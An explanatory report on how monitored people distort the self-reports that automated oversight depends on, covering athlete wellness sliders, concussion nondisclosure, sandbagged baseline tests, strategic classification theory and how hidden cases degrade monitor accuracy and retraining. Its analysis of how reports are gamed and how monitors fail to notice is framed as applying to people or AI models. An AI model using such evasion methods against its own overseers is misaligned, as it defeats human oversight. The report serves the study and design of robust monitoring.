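# How monitored people distort the reports that automated oversight depends on

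## Why automated monitors rely on what people tell them

In automated oversight, software turns data into a score, a flag or a decision about a person or an AI model. The data often comes from the people the system monitors. Athletes rate their own symptoms, pilots fill in health forms, and office workers produce the keystrokes and mouse movements that software counts. These people usually gain or lose something depending on the data, and some of them change what they provide.

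Elite sport offers an everyday example. In *Running the Numbers*, Waugh, Pumpa and colleagues (2026) followed 24 players from one team in the top division of Australian women's football through the 2024/25 season. Each morning, usually between six and ten, every player used an app on her own phone to rate six things: muscle soreness, fatigue, sleep quality, stress, mood and motivation to train. She rated each with a slider from 0 to 10, where 10 was always best, so a 10 for soreness meant no soreness. Her wellness score for the day was the average of the six ratings.

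Waugh and colleagues studied how running loads relate to these ratings, not who got to train. Staff elsewhere do use such answers to decide who trains. For *Monitoring Athletes Through Self-Report* (2015), Saw, Main and Gastin interviewed athletes, coaches and support staff at a national sporting institute. Some staff there wanted athletes to finish the questionnaire before training because they used it to judge whether an athlete was ready. Their software let them quickly view the whole squad, with red flags on entries outside the limits they had set. Some staff also enforced a rule of "no data, no training".

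### From condition to decision

The process goes from a condition to a report, then to a score, then to a decision. Suppose a player is tired and her legs hurt on the morning after a hard match. That is her condition, and her report is where she sets the six sliders. Software averages them and, in many systems, compares the result with her own history. Rebelo, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Training Effects in Athletes*, suggest one standard deviation of the athlete's normal variation as a practical starting point for identifying a meaningful change. The staff then choose a response. Mănescu, Filip and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Athletic Performance*, propose five options: progress the training, maintain it, modify it, temporarily reduce the load, or prioritize recovery.

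Suppose this player usually scores 7.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so that anything under 6.2 raises a flag. This morning she honestly rates soreness 3, fatigue 4 and everything else 7. Her average is 5.8, which raises a flag. If she instead rates soreness and fatigue 6, her average is 6.7 and there is no flag. Her physical condition is the same in both cases and the software calculates both averages correctly, but changing two answers changes the decision.

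The athlete has this power because she alone feels her condition and reports it, and every later step relies on her number. A coach can also notice her limping as she warms up, and at present someone is normally there to do so. Dergaa, Barbaria and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous artificial intelligence agents in sports science*, describe current practice as algorithms that put fatigue scores and injury predictions on a dashboard for a sports scientist to interpret and act on. But a professional team may have 25 to 30 athletes to assess each day, and Rebelo and colleagues point out that coaches often have minutes to decide, working from a brief morning check or an automated summary. Dergaa and colleagues propose AI agents that would alter a training session without waiting for anybody. If clubs adopt them, honest slider ratings will matter more, because fewer people will be watching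 the player when the decision is made.

### Why designers ask at all

Instruments can measure some things about a player without asking questions. The Australian footballers wore GPS units at every training session and match, which recorded how far and how fast they ran. But those measurements don't show how sore a player is. McCall, Wolfberg and colleagues (2023) stress in *A Qualitative Study of 11 World-Class Team-Sport Athletes' Experiences Answering Subjective Questionnaires* that instrument readings and personal ratings are not interchangeable, because an instrument isolates one quantity while a person's rating blends many internal signals at once.

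Clubs rely on a slider partly because physical tests of fatigue have drawbacks. One such test measures creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when muscle fibres are damaged. Rebelo and colleagues note that it reflects muscle stress one to three days after exercise, that results can take from hours to a couple of days, and that levels vary widely between people. These limits make the test a poor fit for a coach who needs an answer before ten o'clock. A self-report takes under a minute, needs no equipment, and can pick up discomfort that objective tests may miss.

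Mood is harder to check independently than sleep. In *Validating Subjective Ratings with Wearable Data*, Spetz, Rogestedt and colleagues (2025) compared athletes' daily ratings in an app with data that was meant to be independent. They used a sensor ring for sleep, but for mood they used a longer questionnaire, the Profile of Mood States, in which the athletes rated 65 statements themselves. They counted it among the objective measures because of its long record of validation.

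Monitors also have to rely on what people tell them about pain, almost by definition. The International Association for the Study of Pain describes pain as always a personal experience that nobody can infer solely from activity in sensory neurons, and says that others should respect a person's report of it. A clinician who followed that advice would have good reasons to take a patient at her word, but distorted reports could mislead her, and they could mislead a monitoring system built on the same principle.

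Concussion can be a serious injury, but it is hard to diagnose. *Gastrointestinal Symptoms After Sport-Related Concussion* (2026) attributes this partly to the reliance on symptoms that athletes report and others struggle to observe, and to the lack of a validated biomarker. Concussions Ontario's *Diagnosis of Concussion*, a guideline page last updated in July 2025, tells patients that clinics cannot yet use blood or saliva samples to diagnose a concussion. Clinicians can examine balance, memory and eyesight, but they also need to ask about symptoms such as headache. The standard sideline instrument, the Sport Concussion Assessment Tool (SCAT), has included a symptom checklist since its first version in 2004. As *Revealing gender differences in concussion reporting* (2025) explains, athletes rate headache, nausea, dizziness and other symptoms from 0 to 6. The ratings are added to give a total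 score, so an athlete who denies every symptom scores 0.

### Stake, ground truth and sensitivity

The stake is what the reporting party stands to gain or lose from the report. A player may pretend to be well if she thinks a low score will lose her a place on Saturday, or pretend to be tired if she dreads a hard session. Saw and colleagues call these "faking good" and "faking bad". In *On-pitch concussion management* (2025), clinicians in elite football describe players faking bad during matches by going down clutching their heads to win a foul or delay the game.

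What people have at stake when they answer a question depends on how the answer will be used, so the same question can carry a large stake in one setting and almost none in another. The app that Spetz and colleagues studied turns nine daily answers into a percentage readiness score and has a coach view meant to help manage upcoming sessions. During the study only the researchers could open that view, so an athlete who reported a terrible night's sleep was telling a researcher. In ordinary use she might be telling the person who picks the team. Evidence that her ratings tracked her sleep during the study does not settle whether they would in ordinary use.

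Ground truth is the actual condition the monitor is meant to detect, whether or not anyone reports it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. If 50 players in a league suffer concussions during a season and the monitor flags 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80 percent. Calculating this requires knowing about the ten cases the monitor missed. A league that learns of concussions only when players mention them can count its flags but not its missed cases, so it may mistake a season with few flags for one with few concussions.

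Strategic distortion means altering, withholding or faking an input to change the system's decision. McCall and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychotherapy research between concealing something and lying about it. The difference may matter a good deal to the person doing it, but a monitor loses the information either way.

### Two things that look like distortion

A missing or wrong report does not prove that anyone meant to mislead, because some people do not recognise what is wrong with them. *Brain health in association football* (2026) gives several reasons why players fail to report concussion symptoms: they are unsure how serious the injury is, the symptoms come on late, or they feel pressure to keep playing. Of these, only the pressure gives players a motive to hide their symptoms.

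Other people answer without thinking. One athlete told Saw and colleagues, "I always just record it as the same thing". Daily repetition encourages this, and enforcement can too. Staff at the institute had punished athletes for skipping the questionnaire by giving them extra training, making them miss sessions or shaming them publicly, and some athletes filled in anything at all to avoid punishment. A "no data, no training" rule has the same weakness, because it penalises athletes for leaving the form blank but not for filling it in falsely.

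These problems are hard to tell apart from the reports alone. A player who enters a 7 for fatigue every morning for a month might be coping well, might be filling in the form without much thought, or might be exhausted and afraid of losing her place. The remedies have little in common. Someone who does not know the symptoms of concussion needs teaching, and someone bored by the form needs a shorter one or a reason to believe that anybody reads it. Neither remedy does much for the exhausted player, who understands the question and has thought about her answer. She needs honest answers to have less serious consequences, or false ones to be more likely to be discovered.

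The line between ignorance and deceit is not always clear. A player can half-suspect a concussion, for example, and decide not to think about it too hard. But designers still need to distinguish the two so that they don't respond to deceit with more educational leaflets or punish people for being confused.

### Four forms of distortion

Strategic distortion takes four main forms, which differ in where they enter the process:

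- Withholding a report: a footballer with a headache after a collision tells nobody.
- Lowering the reference point: an athlete does badly on purpose in a preseason test, so that a poor result after an injury looks normal.
- Shading a routine score: a player who slept four hours moves the sleep slider from 3 to 6.
- Faking a signal that software collects: an employee leaves a gadget nudging the mouse while away from the desk.

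Withholding a symptom or event that the person knows he should have reported is also called nondisclosure. It prevents the process from starting and leaves no false entry for anyone to find later. A shaded score leaves a number that staff could in principle compare with other evidence about the same night or session.

Lowering the reference point takes more foresight, because the athlete has to act before anything has gone wrong. It works wherever a system compares people with their own past. *The preparticipation evaluation of the young athlete* (2025) explains that the American Academy of Neurology and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommend baseline concussion testing so that clinicians who suspect an injury have earlier scores for comparison. Sandbagging is deliberately scoring low on a test, for example to hide later impairment.

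Wellness scores can have the same weakness. Giuliano, Vitucci and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Match-Related Fatigue in Youth Rugby Players*, calculated a readiness index for 28 Italian under-18 internationals from four daily ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. They divided each rating by the player's best rating for the same item during the training camp before the tournament, then averaged the four results. The reference values stayed fixed once the tournament began. A player whose best sleep rating in camp was 5 and who rates his sleep 3 today gets 3/5, or 0.60. If his best rating in camp had been 4, today's 3 would give him 3/4, or 0.75. A player who underrated his sleep in camp could therefore look fresher than he was during the tournament, even if he reported every bad morning truthfully.

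The gadget on the desk shows that the problem extends beyond questionnaires. The software collects its data automatically, without asking the employee anything, but the employee still produces the movements it records and can arrange for something else to produce them. Automatic collection therefore offers less protection against dishonest answers than it can appear to.

### What Goodhart's law leaves out

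People often explain this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. It fits the wellness score well enough, because the score reflects how players feel, but once selection depends on it, it also reflects how much they want to play.

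Goodhart's law is a sound warning, but it gives a designer little help. It does not identify who will distort their reports, by how much, or what stops the others. In a squad where every player has the same coach and fills in the same questionnaire, an established starter might readily report a sore hamstring while a substitute on a short contract hides hers. Another player might misstate her score by a point but feel uneasy about going further. Goodhart's law does not distinguish between these players. It also cannot be used to predict which of two versions of a monitor would hold up better against distortion.

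Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who can alter their data once they know or guess the rule. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes this problem in high-stakes settings such as lending, insurance and hiring, where people who can anticipate how their data will be used may change it to get a better result. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) observes that people will still try to improve their outcomes when the rule is kept secret. Models in this field commonly assume that people alter their data in the easiest way that works, but *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) points to recent evidence that real people depart substantially from that assumption. This is a reason to look at what athletes, pilots and employees do as well as at the theory.

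*Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) concludes that designers should treat a classification system as an incentive mechanism, and judge it by the behaviour it produces as well as by how well it predicts. For monitors that depend on what people report, this leaves two questions. The first is how these systems degrade as people respond to the stakes, and whether the staff reading the scores would notice. The second is which designs make honest reporting worthwhile again for people who could lose a place in the team, a licence or a job.

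## How the choice to misreport is made, and what it does to the monitor

A footballer wakes with a headache two days after a collision, and the morning form asks about symptoms. If she reports the headache, she will miss Saturday's match and may lose her place in the team. Call that cost L. If she hides it, there is some probability d that the staff find out anyway. In that case she still loses L, and she also pays a penalty F, which might be a fine or a coach who no longer trusts her. Hiding the headache has two other costs, which she bears whether or not anyone finds out: the harm she believes she risks by playing, h, and her own dislike of lying, c. Concealment pays when

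L > d(L + F) + h + c

The left side is what she loses by being honest, and the right side is what she can expect to lose by concealing. Suppose L is 10, F is 5, d is 0.2, h is 2 and c is 3, in whatever units she uses. She loses 10 if she reports the headache. Her expected loss from hiding it is 0.2 × (10 + 5) + 2 + 3 = 8, which is smaller, so she hides it.

An established starter with the same headache would miss one match but keep her place, so her L is only 4. Her loss from concealing it would be 0.2 × 9 + 2 + 3, or 6.8, so she reports it. Unlike Goodhart's law, the inequality distinguishes between the two players. A designer can also use it to see what to change, since the first player would do better to report if L fell below 7.5 or d rose above one third.

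Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive nearly the same condition for people who apply for something, such as a loan. An applicant no longer gains from faking when the chance of detection, multiplied by everything she would lose if caught, is at least as large as her net gain from faking undetected. In the notation of the footballer example, this is d(L + F) ≥ L − h − c. Unlike the footballer, their applicant can also improve, for example by earning a credential instead of inventing assets. An injured player rarely has this option, because treatment seldom works before the next match.

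In their main model, the chance of detection depends on which item a person fakes, not on how far she moves it. The risk of detection therefore affects whether she fakes an item, but not by how much. If she will add one point to a slider but not three, something other than that risk is limiting her, most likely c.

### What the inequality leaves out

Loyalty to teammates may lead a player to hide an injury because the team is short of defenders, or to report it because an injured defender lets in goals. Habit doesn't fit the inequality, since someone who has entered a 7 every morning since August isn't weighing reasons for or against it.

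People also misjudge the risks. In the inequality, h is the harm a player believes she risks, so if she blames her headache on dehydration, h is zero, however badly concussed she is. Likewise, d is the chance of discovery she believes she faces. If the staff discover 40% of hidden headaches but the first player thinks they discover 10%, she expects to lose 10 by reporting and 6.5 by concealing, so she stays quiet. At the true rate, her expected loss from concealing is 11. A club that improves its detection without telling the players will therefore catch more of them but won't deter them from hiding symptoms.

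Even so, people do seem to respond to difficulty and expense roughly as expected. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. When offered money to change particular habits, participants changed their outgoing calls and texts more readily than their incoming ones, and texts, which are cheap, more readily than calls. None of them had to lie about an injury, so the experiment gives little evidence of the size of h or c.

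### What hiding does to the monitor's accuracy

In a hypothetical league of 1,000 people, 100 are injured. The monitor flags 90% of injured people who report honestly, and it wrongly flags 5% of the 900 healthy people. If everyone reports honestly, it flags 90 injured people and 45 healthy ones. It clears the other 865, of whom 10 are injured.

Now suppose 40 of the injured hide their symptoms and the monitor catches only 10% of them. It flags 54 of the 60 honest injured people and 4 of the 40 who hide. That leaves 42 injured people among the 897 it clears.

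| | Everyone honest | 40 injured people hide |
|---|---|---|
| Injured, flagged | 90 | 58 |
| Injured, cleared | 10 | 42 |
| Healthy, flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Healthy, cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 58% |
| Injured share of those cleared | 1.2% | 4.7% |

A clearance is now about four times as likely to be wrong, although the software hasn't changed. The monitor still flags 90% of the injured people who answer honestly, so a validation study on volunteers who lose nothing by being honest would show no decline in its performance.

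The 40 are unlikely to be a random selection of the injured. Going by the inequality, they are probably the people with the most to lose by reporting, the weakest objection to lying or the least fear of the injury. The last group is somewhat less worrying if people with bad injuries feel bad enough to report them. This is less reassuring for concussion, because a player can easily mistake a serious injury for a minor one.

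### Why the records look better

Suppose doctors correctly diagnose everyone the monitor flags, and the league records everyone else as healthy. The league would record 90 injuries if everyone reported honestly, but only 58 if 40 people hid their injuries. There were 100 injuries in both cases, but a manager who compared the records could reasonably conclude that injuries had fallen by more than a third, and might credit the monitor.

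The share of flags that turn out to be real injuries visibly drops from 67% to 56%, because false alarms continue while the monitor catches fewer real injuries. Staff could easily misread this drop as a sign that the monitor has become too sensitive. If they then made flags harder to trigger, they would miss even more injuries.

Retraining the software on these records makes the problem worse. Suppose the 40 people who hide their injuries share a pattern of cheerful ratings but fewer sprints than usual on the GPS. Another 60 people show the same pattern for innocent reasons, such as a lighter training plan. Of these 100 people, 40 are injured, but the records contain only the 4 whom the doctors found. Software trained on the records will learn that the pattern carries a 4% risk of injury, below the 5.8% recorded across the league, when the true risk is 40%. The retrained monitor will flag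 fewer people with this pattern, doctors will examine fewer of them, and the pattern will look even safer in the next set of records.

Hospital data can go wrong in the same way. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, define a case by laboratory tests, so an untested patient counts as negative. They describe the same loop when clinicians test some groups of patients less than others. The model underestimates the risk for those patients, and clinicians who rely on it keep testing them too little. The cause differs from concealment, but in both cases the training data record an unconfirmed illness as good health.

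*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) analyzes what happens when an institution keeps retraining a model partly on the model's own decisions. In one small example, the training data start with two qualified and two unqualified applicants. Four new applicants then arrive, having adapted to the previous rule. Three of them are qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. Humans then label two more cases, one as qualified and one as unqualified. The share of examples labeled qualified has now risen from 50% to 70%, so the next model is more likely to label applicants as qualified.

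Xie and Zhang prove that under their assumptions the acceptance rate rises every round. If human labels are scarce enough, the model ends up accepting everyone. In several datasets, the acceptance rate climbed toward 100% with one human label for every twenty from the model. Meanwhile, the share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall.

Their model assumes that people adapt by really improving, as a student does by studying. Moving a slider doesn't make an athlete healthier, so a monitor that counts everyone it clears as healthy would probably do worse than their applicants' model.

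### Moving the threshold

A designer who expects people to distort their answers can try to allow for it in advance. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads it and may change her data, but only if acceptance is worth more to her than the effort and expense of the change. Jury knows how much effort and expense each change takes, and chooses the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded. The paper's opening example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child does at school. If an admissions office used that number, parents would soon acquire books they didn't read in order to raise it.

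The same reasoning works with a single threshold. Suppose a club lets players train if they score 6 or more on the morning form, and 6 is the right cutoff. Each false point brings a player 1 unit of unease and risk, and training is worth 1.5 units to her, so she is willing to add almost 1.5 points to get in. Anyone with a true score above 4.5 can then get in by reporting a 6, and the club lets through players who should be resting. If the club raises the cutoff to 7.5, the same exaggeration gets in only players with true scores above 6, so the rule is accurate again.

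The new cutoff is accurate only because fit players now lie. A player with a true score of 6.5 could have trained under the old cutoff by telling the truth, but now she has to add a full point. If she hates lying three times as much as her teammates do, she will add at most half a point and sit out even though she is fit. The club has then penalised her for being honest, which gives her a reason to stop being honest.

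In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost to qualified people of getting the right decision. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that the social burden rises whenever an institution makes its rule more accurate by accounting for gaming. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with American credit scores. On a wellness form, scrupulous players are among those who find it hardest to change the data.

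To choose the right cutoff, the club must also know what a false point costs its players. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) calls such full knowledge of costs a limiting assumption in most of the field, and adds that today's rule can change tomorrow's costs. Such a change seems plausible here, because once the whole squad is adding a point and a half, adding another half may not trouble anyone. Rough cost estimates can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues deliberately used imperfect ones when they tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

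### Responding less strongly to the report

Exaggeration destroys information because people exaggerate by different amounts. If every player added exactly one point, the coach could subtract it and recover the true scores. When the amounts vary, an 8 might come from a fresh player telling the truth or from a tired one who finds lying easy.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, distinguish a person's natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her by it, from her gaming ability, which is how easily she can push the action higher. They show that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. On the morning form, the same question therefore yields worse information when the decision based on it matters more to players.

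The designer partly controls the stakes by choosing how strongly the decision follows the report. In a second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik model a report as the true condition plus an exaggeration equal to the person's gaming ability multiplied by the weight the designer puts on the report. A weight of 1 means the decision moves one for one with the report, and a weight of 0 means the designer ignores it.

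They work through a case in which true condition and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive designer collects data while nothing depends on it, finds that reports match reality and chooses a weight of 1. People then start to exaggerate. The designer analyses the new data and lowers the weight, people exaggerate less, and the designer adjusts again. This can settle at a weight of about 0.68, where the weight is the best possible one for the data that people produce in response to it. The best weight overall is lower, at about 0.59. Their formulas give these results if the designer also subtracts the average exaggeration:

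| Weight on the report | Share of variation in reports that reflects true condition | Average squared error of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (naive) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (repeated adjustment) | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (best) | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignore the report) | 100% | 1.00 |

The naive rule does no better than ignoring the reports. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 helps because 0.68 fits the data best, so a slightly lower weight barely worsens the fit but immediately makes people exaggerate less.

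A weight of 0.59 is hard to keep. The reports are fairly honest at that weight, so an analyst who studied them would recommend raising it to 0.74. If the designer took that advice, the exaggeration would return. The designer gains only by committing to use the reports less than the data seem to justify. A club would find that commitment hard to explain to the analyst it pays to tune the model each season.

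In this example, most of the improvement comes from noticing the exaggeration, and commitment adds only a little. Commitment can add much more when the people in the worst condition are also the readiest to exaggerate. In an extreme version of that case, Frankel and Kartik find that repeated adjustment is hardly better than ignoring the reports, while commitment removes nearly all the error. Injured athletes may well be such a case, since they have the most to hide.

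In Brazil, by contrast, higher stakes made exam scores more informative about how students later did in college. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, found this by comparing similar students who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school assessment or as an entrance exam for top universities. Higher stakes also widened the gap between rich and poor students, which fits with wealthier students paying for preparation.

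Frankel and Kartik's theory allows for this, because their result can reverse when the designer values gaming ability itself. For example, someone who prepares well for an exam may also study well at university. Similarly, a coach who wants players willing to play through pain might learn something from players who hide their pain, but a doctor looking for concussion would not. The original result is therefore the better guide for medical monitors.

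Björkegren and colleagues tested a form of underweighting in Kenya. They offered people money if an app guessed from their phone use that they were, for example, high earners, and they gave some participants details of the rule behind the guess. Disclosure cut the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average, but by only about 8% for a model that put less weight on habits people could easily change. To build that model, the researchers had to pay people to change their habits and measure how easily they did so. A club can hardly do the same for headaches, because it would have to pay players to hide them.

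### Keeping the rule secret

People find it harder to game a rule they can't see, so the Kenyan result might be read as a case for secrecy. But Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy fragile, because rules leak and outsiders can often work one out by watching whom it accepts. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* shows that hiding the rule can also multiply the decision-maker's mistakes.

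In that model, people arrive one at a time and can't see the current rule. They know the earlier rules, as university applicants know last year's cutoff, and respond to an average of those rules that gives recent ones more weight. Compared with publishing the rule, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people remember old rules for longer. If γ is 0.9, the worst case can have about ten times as many mistakes. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different true conditions that people can disguise as the same report.

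Keeping the cutoff secret backfires partly because it encourages players to inflate their answers even when this won't prevent a flag. A player who knows that scores below 6.2 are flagged, and that she can't plausibly reach 6.2, may as well tell the truth. If she doesn't know the cutoff, she may add a point to every slider in case it helps, and the staff lose an honest report.

The result assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly even after they respond to it, that the decision-maker chooses rules without randomising, and that the decision-maker learns each person's true condition after deciding. Learning the true condition is often impossible when someone hides a concussion and plays on. The multipliers describe the worst case, not a typical one.

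Disclosing part of a rule may work better than disclosing all or none of it. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) defines the price of opacity as the difference in prediction error between an opaque rule and a transparent one. It also describes a way to release information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to cheat. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) treat how much to reveal as a choice the designer makes along with the rule, and note that full disclosure is not always best even where transparency helps.

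Secrecy probably improved accuracy in Kenya because people had no obvious way to guess which phone habits suggested a high income. Hiding the exact cutoff on a symptom form would help much less, because every player knows that a headache counts against her.

### Estimating how much people misreport

Designers who can't prevent misreporting would still benefit from knowing how common it is. They usually can't tell from the records alone, because 58 confirmed injuries could mean 58 injuries or 100. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) presents a method that uses only underreported data to estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, but it can't estimate how common the condition is in either group. The method also assumes that everyone in a group who has the condition is equally likely to have it recorded, whatever their other characteristics.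 This assumption fails if the 40 who hide share a distinctive pattern.

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, improve on this by adding a second dataset, gathered when nobody had a reason to lie. Their main example is Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people. The government pays private Medicare insurers more for sicker members, so insurers can profit by recording illnesses that members don't have. Insurers reply that they record more illness because they look harder for it. The second dataset comes from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, without the incentive to record extra illness.

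The method relies on the fact that only a real illness has consequences. Suppose that in the honest data, people with a certain diagnosis are 20 percentage points more likely to die within the year than similar people without it, while among a private insurer's members the difference is only 15 points. If the illness is equally dangerous in both groups, the likely explanation is that a quarter of the insurer's diagnoses are false, since (20 − 15)/20 is 0.25. The full method makes this comparison after adjusting for differences between patients.

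Nobody knew the true rate of false diagnoses, so Zapzalka and colleagues checked the method indirectly. Insurers have no reason to invent diagnoses that don't affect payment. The estimated rate of false diagnoses was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the two such diagnoses the researchers examined, but clearly above zero for two that raise payments. The check supports the method, but it can't confirm the exact rates.

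The estimate requires reporters to lie in only one direction, which here means that insurers never omit an illness that would earn them money. The illness must have the same effect on similar people in both datasets. The researchers must also have measured everything that influences both the illness and the outcome, which no statistical test can confirm. Finally, the illness must have a strong effect on the outcome, because weak effects make the estimates very noisy.

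A sports league could try to apply the method in reverse to estimate what share of "no symptoms" reports are false. It would need honest data, perhaps from a research study whose answers never reached the coaches. Preseason baselines would not work if athletes deliberately score low on them. Another problem, which the Medicare study largely avoids, is that an athlete who reports symptoms gets rest, and rest changes what happens to her next. The league would therefore have to use an outcome that it measures before anyone acts on the report, such as reaction time the same morning.

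Adams, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Models from Data with Measurement Error*, address the related problem of studying the effects of smoking and opioid use in pregnancy when women underreport both. They treat the true behaviour as missing data and prove three conditions under which researchers can still recover its relationship to an outcome, in this case childhood obesity. Their estimate of how often women underreported smoking agreed with earlier research.

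All these methods produce a rate for a group and do not identify who lied. They also need a lot of data. To keep the margins of error small, Zapzalka and colleagues excluded any diagnosis that fewer than 1% of the members in their sample had. A national league might gather enough reports over several seasons, but a club with 25 players could not.

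## Athletes who hide concussions or lower their baseline scores

Other people can't see most symptoms of a concussion, so a player can often hide them. Former college athletes in the focus groups for *What can family medicine providers learn about concussion non-disclosure* had hidden symptoms from coaches and trainers to avoid missing games.

A player who reports symptoms leaves the match and can't play again until medical staff clear her, which in Major League Baseball can mean at least seven days on a special injured list. This lost playing time is the L in the previous section's inequality, and it starts immediately. The harm from playing on, h, may seem much further off. Corman, Adame and colleagues (2019), in *Socioecological influences on concussion reporting by NCAA Division 1 athletes*, studied athletes from eleven American universities. They conclude that athletes hear mixed messages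 about performance and safety and prioritise performance because they don't see a concussion as an immediate threat.

### How many players hide a concussion

*Unrecognized and Unreported Concussions Among Community Rugby Players* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,037 current and former players, most of them American. Of these, 32.4% said they had left a concussion unreported at some point in their playing lives. The paper classed 42.2% as possibly having failed to recognise a concussion, because they recalled having concussion symptoms more times than they recalled having concussions. The two groups could overlap.

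For *Motivations associated with non-disclosure of self-reported concussions in former collegiate athletes* (2016), Kerr, Register-Mihalik and colleagues surveyed 797 former athletes from one university in the southern United States. Of these, 214 recalled at least one concussion, and 71 of them (33.2%) had never told anyone about at least one of their concussions. Among those who recalled a concussion, the non-disclosure rate was 68.3% for American football players and 11.1% for women from sports with little or no contact.

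The overall rates of 32.4% and 33.2% seem to agree, but the rugby figure is a share of everyone surveyed and the college figure is a share of those who recalled a concussion. The two surveys look quite different when the denominators match:

| | Rugby players | Former college athletes |
|---|---|---|
| Hid a concussion, as a share of everyone surveyed | 32% (336 of 1,037) | 9% (71 of 797) |
| Hid a concussion, as a share of those who recalled one | about 47% (336 of about 712) | 33% (71 of 214) |

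Even these figures don't show that rugby players are less honest. Everyone in the rugby survey played a collision sport, while the college sample included rowers and divers. The rugby survey didn't define concussion, whereas Kerr and colleagues listed symptoms and told people to include knocks they had thought of at the time as "bell-ringers" or "dings". Kerr and colleagues also asked a narrower question, about concussions the athlete had told nobody about, so telling a teammate counted as disclosure.

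Even within American football, the measured rate of non-reporting depends heavily on the denominator. In *Concussion Reporting Critical Among Football Players Surveyed for Short Term Management* (2025), Jacks, Small and colleagues found that 36.5% of all 282 former high-school and college players they surveyed had failed to report a head injury. That is roughly half the football rate in the college survey by Kerr and colleagues, who divided by only the 41 players who recalled a concussion. *Concussion reporting rates at the conclusion of an intercollegiate athletic career* found that, of 161 athletes from various sports finishing their college careers, 11.8% had an unreported concussion and 26.1% had a possibly unrecognised one.

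All these surveys count people who ever hid a concussion, but a monitor's sensitivity depends on the share of concussions that nobody reports. Suppose ten players have two concussions each and five of the players hide one each. Half the players have hidden a concussion, yet the staff learned of 15 of the 20. The share of players who have ever hidden one also tends to rise with age, because each season brings another chance to be injured and keep quiet. *Pilots and athletes* cites estimates that between 30.5% and 69% of concussions go unreported, a range too wide to show whether a league misses a minority of its cases or most of them.

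### Why surveys about hiding may be wrong

Surveys about hiding concussions are also self-reports, so athletes may distort them for some of the same reasons. The rugby survey acknowledges that some players may have understated their concussions to make a better impression. Kerr and colleagues chose former athletes partly because nobody can drop them from a team any more, so they may be franker than current players.

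That choice has drawbacks. Some of the athletes had started college sport in the 1980s, and a person who now thinks an old knock was a concussion may be remembering a headache from dehydration. Only about 22% of those invited completed the questionnaire, and people who had had a concussion may have been more likely to take part. Some of these errors raise the rate and others lower it, and there were no medical records to check either survey against.

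Asking athletes whether they would report future symptoms avoids relying on their memory. *Predictors of Concussion Symptom-Reporting Intention Among Collegiate Athletes* (2024), by Baer and colleagues, analysed answers from 2,649 current athletes at 22 colleges and universities. The athletes rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to report symptoms in seven situations, including during a practice, during a championship game and when symptoms were mild. Women averaged 4.29 and men 4.04, just above the midpoint of 4.

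This measures willingness, and nobody can convert it into a nondisclosure rate. An athlete risks nothing by ticking "likely", but reporting a headache before a final may keep her out of it. Baer and colleagues cite reviews in which the average correlation between intention and behaviour ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. At a correlation of 0.5, intentions would account for only a quarter of the variation in behaviour.

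### The reasons players give

Kerr and colleagues asked the 71 athletes who had hidden a concussion to select all the reasons that applied from a list. The most common was not wanting to leave the game or practice (78.9%), followed by not wanting to let the team down (71.8%). Not knowing it was a concussion and not thinking it was serious enough tied for third at 70.4% each.

Since 78.9% didn't want to leave and 70.4% didn't know they were concussed, at least 49% must have given both reasons, which means they had a motive for hiding an injury they also said they hadn't recognised. Some may have suspected a concussion and preferred not to find out, while others may have kept quiet about what they took for an ordinary knock. Strictly, nondisclosure requires a person to know that she should have reported something, so the 33.2% probably includes people who shouldn't be counted.

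Some groups worried more than others about losing playing time. Among athletes who had hidden a concussion, 82.1% of football players wanted to avoid being kept out of future games or practices, compared with 58.1% of athletes from other sports. In the rugby survey, among players who had hidden a concussion, 38.5% of those who had also had a recognised one gave this kind of reason, compared with 13.6% of those who had not. Perhaps players who have been through the process before know better how much playing time they could lose. But the group with no recognised concussion contained only 22 people, so the comparison is rough.

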